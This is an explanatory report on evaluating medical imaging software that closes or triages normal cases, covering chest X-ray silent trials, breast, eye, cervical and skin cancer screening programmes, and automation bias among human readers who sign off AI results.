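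| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films removed | All AI-negative films | Remarkable films missed | Miss rate among AI-negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% (179) | about 180 | about 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% (344) | about 356 | about 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% (385) | about 410 | about 25 | 6.1% |

Lowering sensitivity from 99% to 98% removes only about 54 more films, and about 13 of those are remarkable, so nearly one in four of the extra films is a miss. For the step from 99.9% to 99%, the proportion is about one in 16. A department should make this calculation for each step it considers, because the average miss rate doesn't show how high the rate is among the last films added. One of the films that the software passed at 98% but not at 99% showed a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had spotted it and referred the patient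 for CT.

Plesner's group also compared the severity of the misses. They set the software's threshold so that it missed as many remarkable films as the clinical reports had, 158 each, and a radiologist graded the misses without knowing which reader had made them:

| Severity of miss | Software | Clinical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

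The software's misses were worse on average, and chance is unlikely to explain its excess of critical misses. Plesner suggests that radiologists take the clinical situation into account and the software does not. He concludes that software that issues normal reports needs a higher sensitivity than radiologists, because matching their sensitivity would lower the standard of care. At the three thresholds in the earlier table, however, the software made fewer critical misses than the reports did.

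In a silent trial, the team should store the software's score for every film, if the supplier provides it, to compare thresholds afterwards. The team should choose the threshold using one part of the data and confirm the miss rate on films from a later period, because a threshold chosen to avoid the misses in one set of films will look better on that set than on new patients.

### Results for other products and populations

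ChestLink has since had a much larger evaluation in the UK, which a group from Birmingham presented at a conference in 2024. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the group compared the software with 82,761 reports. It passed 9,821 films as normal, and 15 of its disagreements with the reports were clinically significant. The presenters gave the miss rate as 0.15% of the films the software passed as normal. Storey's rate on the same basis is 0.25%; the published figure of 0.05% uses a different denominator. ChestLink's lower rate may reflect different patients or reviewers, and it passed only 12% of films, compared with 20% in Storey's trial.

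*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, published in 2026, reviewed 11 studies of normal-case triage. Only two were prospective, one in Singapore (2024) and one in Moscow. The next table includes both, along with a large Indian study from the same review. The reviewers calculated the counts for all three from published accuracy figures.

| Evaluation | Definition of a miss | AI-negative films | Misses | Miss rate among AI-negative cases |
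|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey, five NHS sites | Clinically significant | 12,422 | 31 | 0.25% |
| ChestLink, UK | Clinically significant | 9,821 | 15 | 0.15% |
| ChestLink, Denmark | Any abnormality | 130 | 10 | 7.7% |
| Singapore hospital | Any abnormality | 5,989 | 299 | 5.0% |
| Moscow screening | Any abnormality | 315,491 | 290 | 0.09% |
| Indian multi-site study | Any abnormality | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 0.10% |

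The Indian study has one of the lowest miss rates in the table mainly because only about 3 films in 1,000 were abnormal. The software missed a third of those abnormal films. A department therefore needs to know the software's sensitivity for significant findings as well as the miss rate among AI-negative cases.

The Moscow figures are also doubtful. They include no false alarms among roughly 260,000 flagged films, which would mean 45% of people in a screening programme had an abnormal X-ray. The review gives a range of 1% to 20% for such populations. Perhaps the investigators counted every film that went to a radiologist as correctly flagged. The review, which includes this study by its own team, concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use. However, only two of its 11 studies were prospective, and its pooled specificity could plausibly be anything from 53% to 99.7%. Storey's trial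 is better evidence for an NHS department because it covers ordinary patients and reports how many misses mattered.

### Checking the groups that an average can hide

Storey's 31 misses come to about six per site, too few to compare many groups of patients. A local trial will have even fewer. If a group has 300 AI-negative films and no misses, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. The team should treat a group with too little data as untested and leave it out of the protocol until there is more.

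Older people have more chronic changes, so the software will probably pass fewer of their films as normal. NLP labelling errors are also more common among the oldest patients, so someone should read those patients' reports directly if there are few enough to do so. The team should also compare ethnic groups, since Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software was less sensitive in minorities.

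A trial should report results for inpatients and outpatients separately because inpatients are more often ill. In the 2023 Danish study, ChestLink could remove 11.6% of outpatient films, compared with 7.8% overall, and it missed no critical or other remarkable findings in outpatients. If a trial combines the two groups, the software could pass because of its outpatient results and then put inpatients at risk.

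Portable X-rays, which a radiographer takes at the bedside, are often of lower quality and show tubes and lines that may be in the wrong place. Schalekamp and colleagues excluded bedside films, and the 2023 Danish study included only posteroanterior views, for which patients normally stand, so neither result supports closing portable films unread. In the 2024 study, at 98% sensitivity, the software missed a critical finding, a central venous catheter that may have entered the wrong vein.

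The team can quickly check for equipment problems, without expert review, by comparing the share of films the AI calls negative on each machine. If the share is about 20% on most machines and 35% on one, the team should find out why before it counts misses. That machine may serve healthier patients, or its image processing may be lowering the AI's scores.

Some findings are not on the software's list. In the study by Bramley and colleagues, another Annalise product flagged 22% of GP films using a list of lung cancer findings, while the software in Storey's trial classified 80% of films as abnormal. The patients differed between the studies, and so did the meaning of an AI-negative result, since a film with none of the findings on a cancer list may still show a broken rib. During expert review, the team should record whether each missed finding was on the software's list, because changing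 the threshold will not help detect findings that are not listed.

### Setting the pass mark

The protocol should set the pass mark before the trial starts, because a team that chooses it after seeing the result can justify either passing or failing the software. The pass mark should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, not to the best estimate. In Storey's trial, the best estimate was 0.25% and the upper end was 0.35%, so the software would pass if the mark were 0.4% but fail if it were 0.3%.

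A strict limit on the miss rate also requires many films. If a trial finds no misses in *n* AI-negative films, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 ÷ *n*. To show a miss rate below 0.25%, a department needs at least 1,200 AI-negative films with no significant misses. At Storey's AI-negative share, that means 6,000 films in total. The Singapore polyclinic that Kuang and colleagues studied takes 300 to 450 a month, so it would need more than a year. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* describes a Spanish hospital that compared triage software with an expert on 1,000 films before introducing it. A test of that size could reveal a gross fault but not a miss rate of 0.25%. Small hospitals would do better to run a joint trial with others that use the same product and threshold and see similar patients.

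The department can then weigh the misses against the reading time needed to find them. Radiologists in Sridharan's study took 2 minutes to read a normal film without software. At that rate, reading 400 AI-negative films takes about 13 hours and finds one significant abnormality that the software missed. If an AI-positive film takes 10 minutes, radiologists could read about 80 in the same time, and about 45 of those would have an abnormal report at the rate in Storey's trial. Where films wait for weeks, this is a good reason to read AI-positive films first. It is a reason to close AI-negative films unread only if the department would otherwise never catch up.

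Reasonable criteria would also require that the software miss none of certain emergencies, such as a large pneumothorax. They would require enough AI-negative films to make the change worthwhile and limit approval to patient groups with adequate data. Software that passes should not start closing cases immediately. Plesner's group recommended a prospective trial at one of their thresholds before widespread use, and radiologists could still review the films that the software would have reported. The silent trial's result applies only to the software version, threshold and patients it covered, so a department also needs continuing checks with their own sample sizes.

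### The RSNA debate on autonomous reporting

At RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025, two chest radiologists debated whether software should report chest X-rays on its own. Warren Gefter called fully autonomous reading of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", according to Klenske's report in RSNA's daily bulletin. Saurabh Jha argued for full automation, saying that doctors no longer use the chest X-ray mainly for diagnosis. In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of those who chose to answer voted for Gefter and 31.6% for Jha.

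Jha compared the chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, a "data point" that no pathologist checks by hand. For portable films, he proposed a three-item report on the position of tubes and lines, any change in lung aeration, and any pneumothorax. The comparison fits an intensive care patient who has a film every morning, but not a GP's patient with a cough, whose X-ray may show the first sign of cancer. His argument is harder to support because the accuracy studies are strongest for outpatients like this one and often leave out the portable films that fit his comparison best.

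His pneumothorax item also requires more than some current software can deliver. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and Teague, 2025) followed a report-drafting model in clinical use. Among 97,651 studies, the model flagged 72.7% of those with an unexpected, clinically significant pneumothorax. A model that misses more than a quarter of these cases may help a radiologist but should not replace one. Products designed for triage may do better, but a department would have to test them on bedside films.

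There is better support for Jha's claim that having a radiologist check every film defeats the purpose. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study in which software shortened reading by 1.5 seconds per chest X-ray, or 7.8 hours across 18,680 films over four months. The saving came only from AI-negative films. Radiologists may therefore have to stop reading some films to save much time, although report-drafting tools have saved more than this. But the small saving from assisted reading does not show that it is safe to leave films unread.

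Whether Gefter is right that software is not accurate or reliable enough depends on the task. He was mostly discussing complete reports, for which the evidence is mixed. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist whom RSNA asked to judge the debate, estimates that 15–20% of generated reports contain unsupported statements, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place. However, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of software-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Hong also says autonomous software must produce no unsupported statements, which is stricter than anything hospitals require of radiologists.

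Software that only sorts films into normal and abnormal does not write free text, so the objection about invented statements does not apply to it. According to Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Gefter accepted that AI does well at identifying normal films. Storey's figure of 1 in 400 and ChestLink's figure of 1 in 650 support this. The two speakers therefore disagree less about normal-case triage than the debate's title suggests.

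Gefter would prefer radiologists and software to work together, since they make different mistakes. The LungIMPACT cancers that only one of them flagged are evidence that they do. But EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 trial in which software made radiologists faster but not more accurate, and false "normal" labels made Bernstein's readers less accurate. Working together helps only if the radiologist notices when the software is wrong.

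His objection about drift is harder to answer. He said that autonomous software would need reliable, continuous detection of changes in its performance, which does not yet exist. A silent trial cannot provide this, because it tests one version over one period. It also cannot measure how radiologists would perform once some cases go unread. Nash and colleagues warn that a list with fewer normal films could tire readers and shift their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees would have fewer normal films to learn from. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported its autonomous use.

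## Screening programmes that reduced or removed human reading

Some screening programmes and referral services have gone beyond silent trials and changed who reads which images. They used the software in such different ways that an average of their results means little. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled three prospective trials in breast screening but advised against using the pooled figure. One trial used software to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, one replaced a radiologist with software, and one added software to a single radiologist's reading.

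### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, removed the second of the usual two radiologists from most examinations. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total, and the 0.7% for which the software returned no score. A single reader who was unsure could refer the case to a consensus meeting.

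In the AI group of the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including the AI-negative ones. About 92% of women in that group had one reader instead of two.

The main safety measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a negative screening result and the next scheduled screen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate after two years of follow-up, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cases.

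| Outcome | AI group (53,043 women) | Two readers, no AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The investigators had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met this standard but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

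Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It rises if radiologists find tumours that would otherwise have appeared before the next screen, but also if they find tumours that would have caused no symptoms for years. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still help, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and the increase was mostly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Some women may have had unnecessary treatment, although the number of low-grade in situ cancers, the least dangerous kind, did not rise.

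MASAI tested software that both chose the number of readers and helped them read, so a programme that uses it only to choose the number of readers cannot expect the same results. The software marked suspicious areas on mammograms with risk scores of 8 or more, and radiologists turned on the marks after first reading the images without them. They could see the risk score from the start, and the investigators wanted it to influence them, with low scores discouraging false alarms and high scores discouraging misses. The same influence made Bernstein's readers miss lung cancers when the label was wrong. In MASAI it seems to have done more good than harm overall, but the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the marks.

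Readers were instructed to recall women whose scores were in the highest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. This is reassuring evidence that readers used their own judgement on AI-positive cases, but it is weaker evidence about whether a lone reader would override a low score.

The gain in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the software better, so a new site might see a smaller gain at first. Sites with less experienced readers should also be cautious, because 14 of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The trial used one make of mammography machine and one software version. Some Swedish regions have already adopted the method.

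### PRAIM: "normal" labels and post-read alerts

In PRAIM, a study within Germany's national breast screening programme, two radiologists still read every mammogram, including those the software classed as normal. If either radiologist found a mammogram suspicious, the case went to a consensus conference. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

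The software, made by Vara, labelled about 57% of mammograms "normal" in the worklist. It also gave post-read alerts, but only when a radiologist had called a mammogram normal and the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Because it appeared after the radiologist had reached a decision, it could not influence the first look.

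In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms (1.5%) scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists had already judged many of these suspicious, so they were shown alerts on only 2,233. They changed their assessment in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that readers would otherwise have missed. That may be a slight overcount, because another radiologist also read each mammogram and could have flagged the cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts the radiologist rejected had cancer.

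The "normal" label let radiologists open a list of only AI-negative mammograms and read them one after another. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms without a label or alert, so PRAIM reduced the reading time for AI-negative cases without removing a reader.

### How the choice of viewer could bias PRAIM

Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer or their usual one. A mammogram counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report with the AI viewer, and in the control group otherwise.

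Radiologists could see the "normal" label in the worklist before they chose which viewer to use. Some read all the AI-negative mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Their usual viewer could enlarge all four images together, which the AI viewer could not do at first, and it was easier to show their markings at a consensus conference if everyone used the same software. This sent easy cases to the AI group and left the control group with more of the suspicious ones, so a simple comparison would have made the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was.

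Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they learned of this. They gave more weight to comparable cases, based on which pair of radiologists had read the mammogram and whether the software had labelled it normal. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Measure, per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% higher |
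| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 | 18% higher |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% higher |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% lower |

The change in recalls is the more worrying of the two because it reverses the result. The radiologists who used the AI viewer most presumably also tended to recall more women. Correcting for that is sensible, but the claim that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

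The model also treats all mammograms without a "normal" label alike. A radiologist who saw an obvious lump on one of these may have been more likely to switch to the viewer with better zoom. The control group would then have a disproportionate share of cancers and recalls, so the true gain in detection could be larger than 18% and the recall result less favourable to AI. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways, including an analysis of an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect and had almost none. These checks make a large remaining bias less likely. Two of the investigators worked for Vara, which is a further reason to give MASAI's randomised comparison more weight.

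### What the second look found in AI-negative mammograms

PRAIM's most useful figures for someone considering autonomous reporting are those for mammograms that the software labelled normal and people read anyway.

| AI-negative mammograms | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,700) | 25 (1 in 4,300) |

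With the label, radiologists recalled slightly more of these women but found fewer cancers, whereas complacency would be expected to reduce recalls. The difference in cancers is close to what chance could produce, and different radiologists contributed to the two groups, so the figures neither establish automation bias nor rule it out. Across both groups, readers found a cancer in about 1 in 5,800 AI-negative mammograms. The true miss rate is higher because the minimum follow-up was only 200 days, too short to capture most interval cancers.

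Eisemann and colleagues later calculated what would have happened if every AI-negative mammogram had gone unread, though they did not test this in a trial. The gain in cancer detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read. The gain comes largely from the post-read alerts, and leaving mammograms unread reduces it. A programme that used the alerts and still read every mammogram would therefore find more cancers than one that left AI-negative mammograms unread. The case for leaving them unread has to rest on the time saved and the false alarms avoided.

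### A Spanish trial of unread mammograms, in which people still read them

No published prospective study of breast screening appears to have left AI-negative mammograms unread. The closest is AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, which Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) describe as partially autonomous in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. They assessed each of 31,301 women's examinations under both an AI strategy and a standard one. In the AI strategy, examinations that the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist's reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

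The standard readings protected the women from the software's errors. They also revealed many of those errors, which a programme that actually left the images unread could not have done. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software classed 19,917 examinations as low risk and that the standard readers found cancers in 11 of those women, or about 1 in 1,800 AI-negative cases. It also reports that the AI strategy found 228 cancers in all and the standard strategy 198. The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the standard readers found, including those 11, and found 54 that they missed.

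Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into thin image slices. Based on the share of each type of scan that the software cleared, the miss rate was about 1 in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and 1 in 5,400 for ordinary mammograms. The second figure is close to PRAIM's. The software may be worse at tomosynthesis, or human readers may see more on the slices and catch more of the cancers it misses. Either way, a programme that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on a miss rate from ordinary mammograms.

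The AI strategy required 64% fewer readings, but its recall rate of 5.5%, compared with 4.8% for standard reading, did not meet the trial's criterion for recalls. As in PRAIM, the extra cancers were found in the examinations that people read with AI support. Leaving the other examinations unread added no detections and caused some cancers to be missed.

Looking for those 11 cancers by having one radiologist read all the low-risk examinations would take about 216 hours at PRAIM's average of 39 seconds each, or 20 hours per cancer. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read, and a single reader might not find all 11. This still seems a reasonable use of time in a programme with enough radiologists, and MASAI's use of one reader already saves much of the reading time. A programme that has to cancel screening sessions because it has too few readers could find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

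Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the investigators called for more work on the legal and safety questions before programmes leave images unread. AITIC could not compare interval cancers between the strategies because both were applied to every woman. Evidence on interval cancers may come from sites that use Vara's autonomous product, which was certified in September 2026.

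### Diabetic eye screening: Scotland, IDx-DR and England

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and timely treatment can prevent loss of sight. Screening programmes photograph both eyes and grade the images for signs of damage. Missed disease usually causes harm more slowly than it does in breast screening.

Scotland has used automated grading in its national programme since 2011. The software follows rules that its developers wrote. It looks for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, and checks whether the photographs are good enough to grade. If the photographs are good enough and the software finds no disease, it closes the case with a normal result and no human grader sees the images. Human graders review all other images and decide whether to refer the person to an eye clinic.

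IDx-DR, the American product that the FDA authorised in 2018, makes both decisions. It is for primary care clinics with no eye specialist. A staff member takes the photographs, and the software recommends referral for more than mild retinopathy, recommends another test in 12 months or reports that the images are inadequate. In the main trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and passed about 90% of those without it. Vara has called IDx-DR the first autonomous AI in diagnostic imaging, which is true only if Scotland's rule-based grader does not count as AI.

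Many Americans with diabetes do not have regular eye examinations, and without software to read their photographs, they would often not be photographed at all. This makes it easier to justify software that misses about one patient in eight, even though a careful specialist would do better. Repeating the test each year gives the software another chance to detect a slowly developing disease. It gives less protection when the software makes the same error on the same eye every year, or when a patient doesn't come back. The same miss rate would be much harder to justify in a country where trained graders already see nearly everyone.

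England has so far kept its trained graders. In 2019, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the four UK governments on screening, received a proposal to introduce automated grading. *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (Zhelev, Peters and colleagues, 2021), an evidence review for the committee, found enough evidence to consider some products safe and better value than human grading, but recommended more work on social and ethical questions. The committee decided that more research was needed (UK National Screening Committee, *Automated grading in diabetic eye screening*).

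Newer evidence suggests that some products are as effective as human graders, according to Optometry Today's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026). The committee opened a consultation on automated grading in May 2026 and took comments until 3 August. It stated in *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) that it did not currently recommend automated grading. An English service that wants to use such software to close cases should therefore wait for the committee's decision. Even if the software matches human graders' average accuracy, the committee still has to consider whether it performs as well for each ethnic group and on each type of camera.

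### Cervical cytology: the unread quarter

Laboratories in the United States could leave normal-looking specimens unread by humans long before anyone proposed this for chest X-rays. In a cervical smear test, a screener searches a microscope slide for a few abnormal cells among many thousands of normal ones. In 1998 the FDA approved a machine called AutoPap for the first reading of smears. It scans the slides and ranks them by how likely they are to contain an abnormality. The laboratory could mark the lowest-ranked slides "no further review", issue a negative result and file them without a human looking at them.

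The approval capped this category at 25% of the slides the machine processed successfully. Screeners read the rest in the ordinary way. The machine also selected the slides it ranked as most suspicious, at least 15% of those processed, for a second human reading. Ordinary quality control in US laboratories required rereading at least 10% of negative slides, chosen partly at random, whereas the machine directed the second reading to the slides most likely to contain a missed abnormality. PRAIM's post-read alerts follow the same principle.

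This quality control protected women from the screeners' errors but not from the machine's, because the slides selected for rereading came from the top of the ranking and the unread slides came from the bottom. A laboratory had to sample the unread slides separately to find out what it was missing among them.

If a change in staining lowered every slide's abnormality score, a fixed threshold might leave half of the slides without human reading, while the cap would still leave no more than a quarter unread. But the cap does not limit the miss rate, because a clinic whose patients have more disease may also have more disease in its lowest-scoring quarter. A department that closes AI-negative images would do well to use both a threshold for each image and a cap on the share closed.

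MAVARIC, a randomised trial in Greater Manchester with results published in 2011, compared manual reading with two automated systems on about 73,000 samples. Both systems directed the screener to selected areas of each slide, and one, a successor to AutoPap, also had the "no further review" category. The laboratory also read the automated group's samples manually, so this was another paired test in which people still checked the slides that the machine would have left unread.

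Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate or severe precancerous changes. The investigators concluded that they could not justify introducing it, especially as they were unsure it would save money. Had laboratories used the "no further review" category only for routine screening samples, it would have missed less than 1% of these abnormalities. The loss of sensitivity must therefore have come mainly from slides on which people looked only at the places the machine had chosen.

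That result is evidence against the assumption that some human reading is always safer than none. A person who looks only at the areas the software marks cannot catch abnormalities elsewhere on the slide. The result does not show that unread slides are generally safe, because the unread category contained the easiest slides in a population with little disease. England now tests samples for human papillomavirus first and uses cytology only for those that test positive. These slides are much more likely to be abnormal, so MAVARIC's figure for routine samples would not apply to them.

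### DERM: discharging patients whom a GP was worried about

The NHS uses DERM, software made by Skin Analytics, for people whom a GP has urgently referred with suspected skin cancer. Someone photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the software assesses whether a dermatologist needs to see it. If not, the service can discharge the patient. According to NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, DERM may work alone or with a healthcare professional's review, known as a second read. The algorithm does not update itself.

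This is a more serious step than closing a screening case because every patient here has given a doctor a reason to suspect cancer, which is not true of people invited to screening. DERM is meant to lower the urgency that the GP set, which an upgrade-only rule would forbid. There is a good reason to lower it, since most urgently referred lesions turn out to be harmless and fill the clinics that patients with melanoma need. IR(ME)R does not prevent this because it does not cover photographs.

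NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows DERM to be used while the NHS collects more evidence. This applies to adults on the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway, and only within teledermatology services, where specialists assess images remotely. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its conditional recommendations unchanged, but it could still withdraw its support when the evidence comes in.

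The second read was originally a safeguard for all cases but now applies only to some. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* lets a site move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence in implementation practices". That standard is loose, so a site should define it in numbers before it starts, such as how many discharges a dermatologist must have checked and how many significant misses the site will accept. For patients with black or brown skin, the second read must continue throughout the three-year evidence collection period.

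NHS England's reason is that DERM's results for these patients, though similar so far, come from too few cases to be certain. Skin Analytics says that DERM's certification covers autonomous discharge for all skin types and that the company provides the extra review because NICE recommends it. Both can be right, because certification does not require the same amount of evidence for every group. An earlier draft of NICE's guidance described the second reader as one of the company's own dermatologists, so a hospital should check who does the review and whether the hospital can audit the results.

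One NHS teledermatology service removed the second read after working with the software company for two years, but kept a consultant's opinion for patients with darker skin. The software had assessed 10,737 cases there, with a sensitivity of 97.3% for all skin cancers, meaning it missed about 1 in 37, and a specificity of 74.0% for benign lesions. If 5% of the cases were cancers, about 1 in 520 patients with a negative AI result would have had a missed cancer. If 20% were, it would be about 1 in 110. The type of cancer missed also matters, because melanoma can be fatal, while basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, usually grows slowly and rarely spreads.

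These figures include only cancers that someone eventually found. A discharged patient has no biopsy and, unlike a woman in breast screening, no appointment two years later. An error may stay hidden until the lesion changes and she returns to her GP, perhaps later than she would have without the reassurance. The software also cannot find a melanoma elsewhere on her body that nobody photographed, though a dermatologist who examined her skin might.

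The argument for DERM is that dermatologists also make mistakes and that delays harm patients who have cancer. Skin Analytics quotes NICE's view that DERM may be as accurate as dermatologists' remote or face-to-face assessment, and that it could halve referrals to them. If so, the freed appointments could benefit many patients. The evidence is strong enough for supervised use with careful follow-up, but it is weaker support for removing the second read at a new site. A new site could first keep the second read and count how often the reviewer reverses a discharge.

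### The programmes compared

| Software's action | Eligible population | Human reading retained | Later check | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one or two readers (MASAI) | Swedish women invited to breast screening | At least one radiologist for every mammogram | Interval cancers over two years; next screen | Randomised trial of about 106,000 women |
| Label mammograms normal and give post-read alerts (PRAIM) | German women aged 50–69 in breast screening | Two radiologists for every mammogram | At least 200 days of follow-up; longer follow-up planned | Observational study of 461,818 women, open to bias from the choice of viewer |
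| Class low-risk mammograms as normal (AITIC) | Spanish women aged 50–71 in breast screening | None in the AI strategy, but two radiologists also read every examination separately | The separate readings of the same images | Paired trial of 31,301 women; no interval cancer comparison |
| Issue a "no disease" retinal result (Scotland) | People with diabetes in the national programme | Human grading of all other images | Next eye screen | National use since 2011 |
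| Refer or ask to return in a year (IDx-DR) | Adults with diabetes in US primary care | None before the result; a specialist examines those referred | Repeat test in 12 months | Prospective trial with 900 people enrolled |
| File slides as "no further review" (AutoPap and its successor) | US cervical smears, up to 25% of processed slides | All other slides, with a second reading of at least 15% | Next smear; the second reading does not cover unread slides | MAVARIC, in which people also read the slides manually |
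| Discharge patients with benign-looking lesions (DERM) | Adults urgently referred in England with suspected skin cancer | Second read for black or brown skin, and for others until the site moves to autonomous use | Evidence collection over three years; otherwise the patient must return | NHS performance data, including one service with 10,737 cases; no randomised trial of discharge |

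## Making human sign-off an independent check

Most of these programmes kept a person to sign each result, and many hospitals will treat that signature as their main protection against the software's errors. It protects a patient only if the person signing would notice when the software is wrong. A reader can decide what the image shows before considering the software's result, or start from that result and look for a reason to object. The signed report looks the same either way, so a department can't tell from its reports which approach the reader took.

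Radiologists may be tempted to ratify AI-negative results without looking at the images because disease is rare among these cases. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, about 1 in 400 AI-negative films had a clinically significant miss, so a radiologist who signed them all unseen would be right about 99.75% of the time. At 200 films a day, that radiologist would sign off a miss about every two days but seldom find out, so the list would still seem safe after months. Time pressure adds to the temptation, as does batch approval, which lets a radiologist sign a whole list with one click without opening an image.

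### Experiments with wrong software results

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a category suggested by what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

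| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. A hospital may not see a fall of exactly this size. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the investigators did not compare these results with unaided reading, so the gap between the columns may partly reflect right suggestions raising the first, not just wrong ones lowering the second. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the readers were responding to a simulated product rather than one in clinical use.

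In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heat maps of the areas that had influenced the software. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw the wrong advice before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it only after reading the mammogram themselves, they changed their assessment to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Reading first therefore gave almost no protection when radiologists could freely change their assessments.

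These experiments used advice that was wrong in either direction, but for AI-negative cases the more relevant errors are missed cancers. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such misses in *Automation bias in action*, using a commercial product's real errors. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with the software's marks. For the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to between five and six.

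The readers did better with the software's false alarms. On 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one example, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided and two did so with the software, although it put three marks on the images. Its highest score in that example was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

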